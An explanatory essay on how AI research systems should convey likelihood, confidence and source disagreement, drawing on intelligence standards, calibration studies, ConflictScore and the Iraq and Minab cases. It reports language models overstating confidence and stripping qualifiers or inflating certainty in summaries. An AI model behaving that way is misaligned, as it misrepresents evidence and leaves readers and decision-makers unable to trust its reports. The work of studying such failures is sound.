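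On 50 tasks, both changes raised recall from about 65% to 70%, with no loss of overall quality. The gain in recall is not much larger than the margin of error and could be due to chance. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction. With these changes, about three in ten sentences that needed a citation still lacked adequate support.

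## Stating how likely a judgment is and how good its evidence is

A reader who has checked the citations still needs to know how sure to be of the conclusion. US intelligence analysts separately state a judgment's *likelihood*, which is how probable it is, and their *analytic confidence*, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that probability are.

### Two coins and a freighter

After thousands of tosses of an ordinary coin, we can say with high confidence that its chance of landing heads is 50%, and one more toss would barely change that estimate. Now suppose a magician has a coin with either two heads or two tails, and nobody in the audience knows which. The chance of heads is still 50%, but confidence in that figure should be low, because a single toss will change it to 0% or 100%.

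The current version of ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the number and quality of sources, and on how well the analyst understands the subject. The National Intelligence University reviewed the agencies' guidance on choosing a confidence level and found that all of it gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also included the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception. By these standards, the belief that Iraq had mobile laboratories deserved low confidence, however probable the analysts thought it was, because nearly all the evidence came from one source, Curveball.

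ICD 203 has no numerical scale for confidence, but it does have one for likelihood. Analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
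| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Some probability bands are much wider than others, so an "unlikely" event may have a 40% chance of happening. A product that mixes terms from the two sets has to include a note saying that the two sets are equivalent.

The directive also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread because "high" and "unlikely" seem to contradict each other. According to the National Intelligence University, questions from senior readers showed that such sentences confused them. An analyst could instead write: "The freighter likely carried machine tools. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because nobody has inspected the crates."

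### How readers interpret the words

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

A fixed scale should prevent this, but only if readers know it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. Some people saw the probability words without the scale. Others could click a link to the official table, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets after it.

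The researchers scored each answer by how far it overlapped the official range. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges together cover 19 points and share 10, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. The link and the hover text made little difference. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier study of climate reports in which people opened a linked table only about one time in eight.

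The measure is strict, so an average of 66% is better than it may seem for people who had the answer in front of them. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60%, even though that range is entirely within the official one.

Putting the number before the word may help further. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment comparing "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the possible range, as if "unlikely" meant something that never happens, whereas with the number first, their errors were spread fairly evenly in both directions.

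Averages can hide how much readers disagree. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, found that people took "very likely" to mean 84% on average, which is within the official band. But the estimates varied widely between studies and between people in the same study.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A numerical probability is easier to understand than a word like "likely", and others can check it later. Forecasts are well *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

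The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of each forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose four analysts forecast whether each of ten ships will dock this week. Analysts A, B and C all think the same five ships are more likely to dock. Four of those five do, along with one of the other five. Analyst D gives every ship a 50% chance.

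| Analyst | Stated chances for the two groups | Average gap between forecast and result | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 20% | 0 points | 0.16 |
| B | 95% and 5% | 15 points | 0.18 |
| C | 60% and 40% | 20 points | 0.20 |
| D | 50% and 50% | 0 points | 0.25 |

B is overconfident and C is underconfident. D is perfectly calibrated, since half of the ships docked, but D's forecasts are useless for telling which ships will dock. A test that measures only calibration would rank D and A equally.

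The Brier score combines both qualities, and statisticians can separate them again:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Half the ships dock, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate the ships that dock from those that don't. The docking rates of the two groups, 80% and 20%, are each 0.3 from the overall rate of 50%, so A, B and C all have a discrimination of 0.3² = 0.09. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its docking rate, which for B is 0.15² = 0.0225. B's score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.0225, or about 0.18.

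Ten forecasts are far too few for a real test. If one more of the ships A thought likely to dock had failed to do so, the share that docked would have dropped from 80% to 60%, and A would have looked badly overconfident.

### How well calibrated people are

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, but the finished reports omitted these numbers. The average Brier score was 0.074, made up of 0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error. In 94% of cases, the forecast was on the right side of 50%.

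The limited miscalibration in the analysts' forecasts came mainly from underconfidence. Treating their 75% as 90% and their 90% as 100%, with similar changes lower down the scale, would have cut the typical gap between forecast and result from about 13 percentage points to 5.

Some of the questions were probably easy. For example, one forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would start a war within six months, and most countries don't start a war in any given six months. But the underconfidence was greater on the harder questions, so easy questions don't explain it well. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

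About a fifth of the numbered forecasts in the 2014 study were too vague to judge clearly whether they had come true. The main results exclude these forecasts, but counting them as partly right or unknown raises the Brier score only to 0.090.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% to everything. A randomly chosen group who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others.

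The two results are compatible. Friedman's participants answered a survey quickly, while the Canadian analysts were specialists whose managers reviewed their forecasts before publication. The questions also differed, so the scores don't show how much of the gap is due to review. A developer who claims that an AI system is better calibrated than people should say which people, and test the system and those people on the same questions.

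Few agencies could supply the figures for such a comparison, because most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*).

Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe the statements he put to them. He asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%. Anyone can run the same check on a language model by asking about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations.

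### Getting a confidence figure from a model

A developer can ask the model how sure it is, but the model may overstate its confidence. Models learned to write from people, who often sound surer than they should be, and later training may reward decisive answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

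Another method uses the probabilities that the model calculates as it writes. Before each *token*, a word or fragment of a word, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gives "centrifuge" a probability of 0.98, it is almost certain to write that word. But these probabilities apply to the wording, so a model that could write either "machine tools" or "industrial lathes" will divide the probability between them and give each a lower one, even if both describe the same kind of cargo.

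The developer can also ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. Counting this way avoids the wording problem if another program groups answers that mean the same thing. Repeating the question multiplies the computation needed, which matters for an agent that takes several minutes to answer once.

All three methods can measure how steady the model's answer is without measuring how good its sources are. Suppose a search about the freighter returns five pages that all repeat one exile group's story about centrifuge parts. The model may report 95% confidence, give "centrifuge" a probability of 0.98, and name centrifuge parts in ten answers out of ten. But five copies of one report are no stronger evidence than the original, which justified a probability of only 31% in the earlier calculation. Running a new search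 for each answer won't help if it returns the same pages.

Low agreement between attempts is more informative than high agreement. The reader should not rely on any of the answers if ten attempts produce four different cargoes, but even when all ten agree, someone still has to check where the answer came from.

Assessing analytic confidence therefore requires separate information, most of which a system with good provenance records already has: the number of independent sources, their grades, their dates, and the assumptions that connect them to the conclusion. The system can also remove the most important source and estimate the probability again. If the probability falls from 90% to 40%, the system should report in its synthesis that the judgment depends on that source.

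### Research agents and long reports

In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how well small research agents judge their own answers. Their main agent used Qwen2.5-7B, searched Wikipedia, and answered short factual questions from eight test sets. After training that rewarded correct answers, it was right 37% of the time.

The table compares several ways of getting a confidence figure from it. "Average gap" is the difference between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. "Separation" is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

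| Method | Average gap | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent | 52 points | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Ask, then rescale the answers | 15 points | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Token probabilities | 32 points | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Train with a reward based on the Brier score | 19 points | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Train with DualStake | 18 points | 0.71 | 0.22 |

When simply asked for its confidence, the agent got a Brier score twice as bad as it would have by always answering 50%. Token probabilities were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling produced the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy, but the result is much like Analyst D's. Rescaling barely changed how well right answers were separated from wrong ones, and its Brier score matched that of always answering 50%.

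During training, DualStake rewards an agent with its stated confidence for a right answer and deducts the same amount for a wrong one. The confidence is limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent with a 60% chance of being right would gain 0.12 on average by saying 60%, but 0.18 by saying 90%. The reward therefore encourages it to say 90% whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 10% otherwise. By contrast, a reward based on the Brier score is highest on average when the agent states its true chance of being right.

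DualStake still did better than the Brier-based method on all three measures, though only slightly on the gap. But an agent that always gave its average accuracy, about 37%, as its confidence would have had a Brier score of about 0.23, close to DualStake's 0.22. DualStake's main gain is in separation, which helps a reader decide which answers to check first.

Xu and colleagues also compared the confidence the agent stated just after its last search with the confidence it stated after writing an answer. The earlier figure was better calibrated. When they altered the model's internal state where it gave the earlier figure, the later figure moved about five times as much as when they altered its state at the answer. The later figure therefore partly repeats the earlier one, so a reader who sees both doesn't have two separate checks.

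These were small models answering questions with one known answer, so the results don't show how well the leading commercial agents are calibrated. A long report is also harder to score. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) points out that open-ended research has no answer key to calibrate against, and proposes estimating confidence at stages while the agent writes.

A single likelihood for a whole report would mean little. If a report makes 40 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is 13%. Readers need a likelihood for each important judgment, and somebody has to check a sample of those judgments later to find out whether the likelihoods were accurate.

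### Qualifiers that disappear in summaries

Even a careful estimate in a source can lose its qualifications when a model summarises it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a finding:

- Replacing a result about particular people with a statement about a whole group.
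- Changing the past tense to the present, so that "was associated with" becomes "is associated with".
- Turning a description into a recommendation.

In one example, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them, leaving out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the length of the trial.

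Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. When simply asked to summarize the abstracts, Llama 3.3 included such conclusions in 89 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and DeepSeek in 46. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by three AI systems as in summaries that experts wrote for the medical service *NEJM Journal Watch*.

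Checking for a change of tense is a strict test, since many readers would see little difference between "was associated" and "is associated". The study also measured how widely a claim applies, which is different from how certain it sounds. For example, a summary can keep the word "may" and still extend a finding from 200 patients to everyone.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested certainty directly, on later models. They had models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports, then asked GPT-5.4-mini which version sounded more certain. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgments matched the average of human readers better than a typical individual reader's did.

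The table shows what happened when larger models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy:

| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 70% |

Newspaper style, which encourages stronger verbs such as "discovered", probably doesn't explain all of the change. By the same measure, news stories that people wrote about these findings differed in certainty from the originals only 24% of the time. Those writers were doing their ordinary jobs and may have had other information, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The models also changed the certainty of many sentences when asked only to paraphrase them.

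GPT-5.4 mostly erred towards caution, so not all models tend to overstate. Models changed the certainty of a smaller share of claims in whole academic abstracts than in single sentences, but a larger share of those changes were overstatements. When five smaller models paraphrased, simplified or summarised the abstracts, they changed the certainty of between 15% and 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues had checked this version of their measure against human readers less thoroughly than the single-sentence version.

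Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. After one paraphrase by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the sentences from X-ray reports were more certain than the originals, and after five, 40% were. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. Many research agents pass text through several programs before the final report, and the analyst in the ship case used AI twice, first to produce the finding and then to format it.

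The sources themselves may also contain fewer qualifiers than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in the abstracts of machine-learning papers became 22.8% less common after chatbots spread. AI editing may be responsible, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in how researchers write.

Asking a model to be accurate does not reliably solve the problem. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Belem and colleagues got better results by telling models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty. For news rewriting, this cut the share of sentences whose certainty changed from 64% to 42% and made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

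The studies disagree about the effect of *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Setting it to zero reduced broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests but increased changes in certainty in Belem and colleagues' tests. A developer should test the setting on the specific task before relying on it.

It may be safer to check qualifiers with ordinary software than to rely on the model to preserve them. When a system extracts a claim, it can store the source's exact wording about probability, any stated numbers, and the group or period the finding covers. The software can then compare these with the finished synthesis and flag a sentence that changes "unlikely" to "very unlikely" or drops "may".

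## Telling the reader that sources disagree

A summary can omit a whole objection as easily as the word "may". In 2002, and again before a strike in 2026, people in the US government recorded doubts that did not reach the readers who needed them.

### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

The National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons relied on Curveball for its claims about mobile laboratories. It had a classified version, in which agencies recorded their objections to judgments they disagreed with, and a public "white paper", which the CIA released a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment later compared the two and found "striking differences".

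The Senate Intelligence Committee gave these differences their own section in its 2004 report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee found that the white paper omitted key dissents and overstated what the US knew about Iraq's stockpiles. In one place it added threatening language missing from the classified version. The committee concluded that cutting the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public". The National Security Archive (2004) lists the report's pages on the white paper among those still blacked out while the CIA reviewed them, so the public did not get the full criticism at first.

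The CIA's white paper kept some objections but weakened them. In the classified estimate, the Energy Department judged that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably not for enriching uranium. In the white paper, the CIA wrote that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that these specialists included the Energy Department, whose laboratories had the most expertise in uranium centrifuges.

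The CIA's public white paper on Iraq may never have been a true summary of the classified estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate. Some dissents may be missing because the CIA wrote the public text first, though it still had time to add them. Members of Congress could read the classified version, but few read all 92 pages.

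Restoring the dissents would not have fixed every problem with the estimate. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee also found that the agencies had either overstated the estimate's main judgments or made them without support from the underlying intelligence. Showing every disagreement among sources does not correct a mistake they all share.

### The note about a school in Minab

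Missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead. As of June, the US had not officially admitted causing the harm, although officials had confirmed its involvement to reporters. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so all accounts of the cause come from the press and its sources.

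The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation. The US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The note never reached commanders. The military reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

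CNN's sources described a different failure. They said the Pentagon's targeting platform contained warnings about outdated intelligence on Iran, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes that motive to three sources, but CNN's own text, which the Californian broadcaster KEYT carried, attributes it to two.

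Both accounts can be true, but they call for different fixes. Linking the databases would have delivered the analyst's note, but it would not have stopped a commander who had already seen a warning and gone ahead. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary asking why officials had "ignored" the analyst's concerns, which assumes that somebody read them. His letter relies on the same press coverage, so it doesn't confirm either account.

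The reports also differ on AI's role. The military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting software, which had Anthropic's Claude model built in. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame, and that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Three other accounts cover the strike on the school: Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

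| Account | What it reports | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March | People building target lists missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign |
| IBTimes UK, September | Outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed | Reports of an unreleased Pentagon review |
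| EconoTimes, October | Maven recommended the school site as a target | Bloomberg |

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Software can recommend a site because people left it on a list, and in the same case the staff who might have caught the mistake can be missing. But IBTimes UK's headline presents one of several reported causes as the only one. The public evidence best supports outdated intelligence as the explanation, and nobody outside the investigation can say how much AI contributed.

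### How ConflictScore works

An AI system cannot pass on a disagreement that it hasn't noticed. *ConflictScore*, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Microsoft published in June 2026, offers a way to measure whether an answer presents something as settled when its own documents disagree about it. The method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
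2. It compares each claim with each document on its own, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant.
3. Software calculates two scores from the labels. The first, CS-C, is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side. For the second, CS-R, the software takes each claim's contradicting documents as a fraction of all the documents that support or contradict it, and averages these fractions over all the claims.

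Lower is better for both scores. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so answers that mention both sides score better. In September 2025, the search engine Perplexity answered a question about vaccination with the claim that everyone should get vaccinated. Some of the pages it had found listed exceptions, so they contradict the answer. If the answer had recommended vaccination except for people with certain severe allergies, pages on both sides would have supported part of it, and there would have been no conflict to count.

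The researchers illustrate the scores with an answer that contains six claims. Each claim has at least one supporting document. FActScore, a metric from 2023, treats the documents as a single body of evidence and accepts any claim that one of them supports, so it would give this answer a perfect 1.0. But four of the six claims also have documents against them. The counts below are invented, but they produce the same scores as the researchers' example:

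| Claim | Documents for | Documents against | Fraction against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

CS-C is 4 / 6 = 0.67. The fractions add up to 2.27, and dividing by six gives a CS-R of 0.38. The two undisputed claims add nothing to that total, so the four disputed ones average about 0.57, whatever the real counts were. The answer therefore has a perfect FActScore even though, on average, more documents contradict its four disputed claims than support them.

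CS-C misses some bad claims. If every document contradicts a claim, CS-C does not count it as a conflict, because no document supports it. CS-R gives the same claim the maximum of 1. An invented claim that no document mentions doesn't count as a conflict either. A developer would also need to check citations to catch such claims.

The method is also slow, because the model has to compare every claim with every document. A synthesis with 40 claims and 200 documents needs 8,000 comparisons. Showing the model all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, since models tend to merge conflicting claims or overlook contradictions in long inputs.

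### How well it finds conflicts

To test the labelling step, the researchers assembled ConflictBench from five existing datasets. Each of its 2,293 examples pairs a claim with a set of documents, and 1,280 of them contain a conflict. Some conflicts come from ambiguous questions, some from false passages that other researchers wrote to create conflicts, and some from real web pages with opposing opinions, which Wan and colleagues had collected to study what convinces models.

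| Model that labels the documents | Conflicts it found | Flags that were correct | False alarms on the opinion pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 98% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 90% | 97% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 96% | 29% |

The last column gives the share of conflict-free claims that the model wrongly flagged. It is the best guide to real use, although it covers only 79 claims. In the other datasets, the researchers made most of the conflict-free examples by combining one supporting document with two random documents on other subjects, which a model can easily identify as irrelevant.

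False alarms matter more when conflicts are rare. Suppose 20 of the 100 claims in a synthesis are in conflict, and Gemini performs as it did on the opinion pages, where it found 94% of the conflicts. It would correctly flag about 19 claims and wrongly flag about 13, so about four in ten flags would be wrong.

The researchers examined 50 of Gemini's roughly 150 errors by hand. In 28 of them, the dataset's label was wrong or out of date, so the model probably did better than its score suggests. In another 11, a single document contradicted itself. One article reported research suggesting that cats can read human emotions, then concluded that there was no evidence they could read our thoughts or emotions. Six were errors of inference. In one, "Poole Harbour" had been replaced with the name of a British runner, but the model still accepted the passage as evidence that Brownsea Island is in Poole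 Harbour. The last five involved mix-ups, such as confusing two people with the same name.

### Asking models for balance

The researchers then scored whole reports. They asked three models to write three paragraphs about each of 100 contentious questions from the opinion pages, using pages that disagreed. A plain prompt did not mention disagreement. A "balanced" prompt asked the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and a more detailed prompt told it to attribute information, note conflicts explicitly, and avoid definitive claims unless the sources agreed. The table shows the share of claims in conflict (CS-C), with CS-R in brackets.

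| Model | Plain | Balanced | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% (0.146) | 50.4% (0.142) | 50.2% (0.141) |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% (0.152) | 51.0% (0.145) | 51.2% (0.146) |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% (0.171) | 52.0% (0.164) | 55.8% (0.185) |

The prompts hardly changed the scores, and the detailed one made Qwen's worse. With only 100 reports per setting, differences this small could be due to chance.

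But the reports may have improved more than the scores show. For example, the sentence "Some doctors recommend fasting for people with diabetes, while others warn against it" has partial support from pages on both sides and no conflict if the program treats it as a single claim. If the program splits it at the comma, pages on the other side may contradict each of the two resulting claims. The same sentence can therefore score 0% or 100%. The researchers suspect that this is why the detailed prompt did badly, since it asked for this kind of attributed statement. Until somebody reads the reports to check, the result is weak evidence that prompting doesn't work.

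Telling a model about specific conflicts seems to help more than a general request for balance. In a test of ConflictScore, four models answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with ten web pages provided per question. Each model then saw the conflicts that ConflictScore detected when run on its answer, and answered again. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a prompt that only asked for care with the evidence raised it to 86.8%. On questions with a detected conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini gained much less, correcting 16 answers and getting 8 wrong that it had first got right. The comparison somewhat favours ConflictScore, because only the models that received its feedback had a second attempt.

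In one of the spoiled answers, a model had correctly said that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It changed its answer after being told that several authoritative-looking pages described chewing as illegal too. ConflictScore treats all documents as equal, so it can show that pages disagree but not which ones are trustworthy. Asking a model to rate the pages' trustworthiness first barely helped, raising one model's accuracy from 85.0% to 85.2%. Copied pages also distort the scores. If one page supports a claim and five copies of another contradict it, the fraction of pages against the claim is 0.83. Merging the copies lowers it to 0.50.

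### Ways to show a disagreement

A system that finds a conflict can usually report it most safely in a sentence next to the disputed claim, because anyone who copies the paragraph will also copy the warning. For the Minab strike, the sentence might read, "Press reports disagree about whether AI contributed, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026." The sentence should identify who disagrees and why. The CIA's white paper offered readers something like "some believe," which hid the expertise of the people who disagreed.

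A dissent note can include the other side's reasoning. In the classified Iraq estimate, the objecting agencies could explain their objections themselves. In an AI report, the model has to write the note for a source whose claim it may have just rejected. It should quote the source's key words, because a paraphrase may soften the objection. A separate note is also easy to drop when somebody shortens the report. Software can prevent this by storing the objection with the claim and requiring any shorter version that keeps the claim to keep at least a clause about the objection.

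Three or more accounts are easier to follow in a table than in a paragraph. The table on Minab also has a column for where each account got its information, which matters most when several accounts have the same origin. For example, six retellings of CNN's story about the Chinese ship should share one row. But all rows in a table look equally important, so an anonymous post will look as important as a government inquiry unless the writer adds a column for the source grade or leaves the post out.

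A range suits conflicting numbers only when the sources are measuring the same thing with some error. For the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza, "between 250 and 471 dead" would suggest that 360 is a good guess, although neither source gave any reason to think so. It is better to give both figures and say whose they are. For Minab, the gap between 156 and 157 is too small to justify a range.

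Maps and dashboards make disagreement easy to hide. If a freighter's tracking signal and a satellite photograph put it in different places, a map with a single dot shows only one position and hides the conflict. It could show both positions, each labelled with its source and time. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that very high-quality visuals can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. It recommends that agencies show uncertainty with overlays, pop-ups or similar features, but it offers no test of whether these work. Hover text made little difference in Wintle and colleagues' experiment on probability words, which is some reason to doubt that they do, so a serious conflict should be visible without a click.

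Showing a warning may not be enough. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting platform already contained warnings about old intelligence on Iran. Software could block approval of a target until a named person records why the warning doesn't apply. This would slow commanders down on purpose, but if every trivial discrepancy triggered it, they would soon type anything to get past it.

### When a minority view earns its space

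Journalists use the term *false balance* for coverage that gives a weak position the same standing as a strong one. Critics have a good case against showing every dispute. One study that *ConflictScore* cites found contradictory evidence for a quarter of ordinary questions, even unambiguous ones. On the contentious subjects in the report-writing test, about half of the claims were in conflict, so marking each one would put a warning on every second claim. Most of these disputes were also lopsided. For GPT-5.4-Mini with the plain prompt, on average no more than about 28% of the documents that took a side on a disputed claim opposed it (the CS-R of 0.146 divided by the CS-C of 0.513).

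The number of documents that support a view measures how often people have published it, which is a poor guide to whether it deserves attention. A rule that dropped any view with less than, say, a third of the documents behind it would have failed in Minab, where one analyst's note contradicted several reviews that had left the building on the target list. The reviews were probably not independent, since they kept the same outdated entry. The rule would also let anyone with enough websites push a true account out of the synthesis.

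A better rule is to include a minority view if it rests on its own evidence, nobody has adequately answered that evidence, and the reader might act differently if the view were true. The Energy Department's view of the tubes meets this test because it came from technical analysis and bore directly on the case for war. The Minab note meets it too. If a web page gives the wrong release date for a television season, the system can leave that date out without comment because the correct one is easy to confirm.

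Under the second condition, the threshold depends on what is at stake. A 5% chance that a building is a school is far too high to leave out of a report on whether to bomb it, but almost nobody would care about a 5% chance that a freighter carried lathes instead of milling machines.

A synthesis should include a view that passes the test, but need not give it equal space. A synthesis about the freighter should include the exile group's story about centrifuge parts, because it would change what a commander does and nobody has disproved it. One sentence is enough, and it should include the fact that the story comes from a single man whom nobody has checked, so that the reader can see how much weight the disagreement deserves. Where people disagree about values or about advice such as fasting, there may be no error to find, and the synthesis should describe each serious position in terms its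 supporters would accept.

A synthesis should mention some false claims because the reader has probably already seen them. For example, a synthesis about the strike on Evin prison should mention the fake video and say that it is probably AI-generated, and why. Otherwise, a reader could assume that the system had missed it.

The rule is harder to automate than a count, because someone has to decide whether an objection has been answered. A model that follows repeated text, as those in Schuster and colleagues' tests did, may treat an objection as answered when the majority has only repeated its claim. A system should therefore list the views it left out, with a reason for each, and a person should read the ones that would have changed the decision.

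## What readers take from a fluent report

Readers can come away from a report too confident if they judge it by how well it reads, even if it discloses every serious disagreement among its sources. The hypothesis is that smoother or longer prose makes readers surer than they should be, even when the evidence is the same.

Suppose researchers want to test how polish or length affects readers of a report on whether a freighter carried machine tools. They could compare rough notes with polished paragraphs, or a 50-word version with a 500-word one. Every version has to rest on the same documents and give the same likelihood. If one version also adds a citation or drops a "probably", the researchers can't tell which change affected the readers.

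Higher confidence in the polished version of a report doesn't by itself show that polish misleads readers. If readers give the rough version a 60% chance of being true and the polished one 75%, and 75% of such reports are true, the polish has improved their calibration. Researchers therefore need many reports, some true and some false, to compare readers' confidence with how often the reports are right. They also need to test whether readers can tell the true reports from the false ones and whether polish changes how readers act, since people may rate a text highly and still check it.

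*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that fluent writing used to take effort, so readers had some reason to treat it as a sign of quality. People can now use a model to produce fluent writing about anything with almost no effort, but readers may still treat fluency as a sign of quality.

### Longer explanations and smoother prose

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the US estimated the chance that answers from three language models were right. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation. Some were multiple-choice exam questions and others were trivia. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

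In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The table shows separation, which measures how well right answers are distinguished from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues used the same measure, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
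| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

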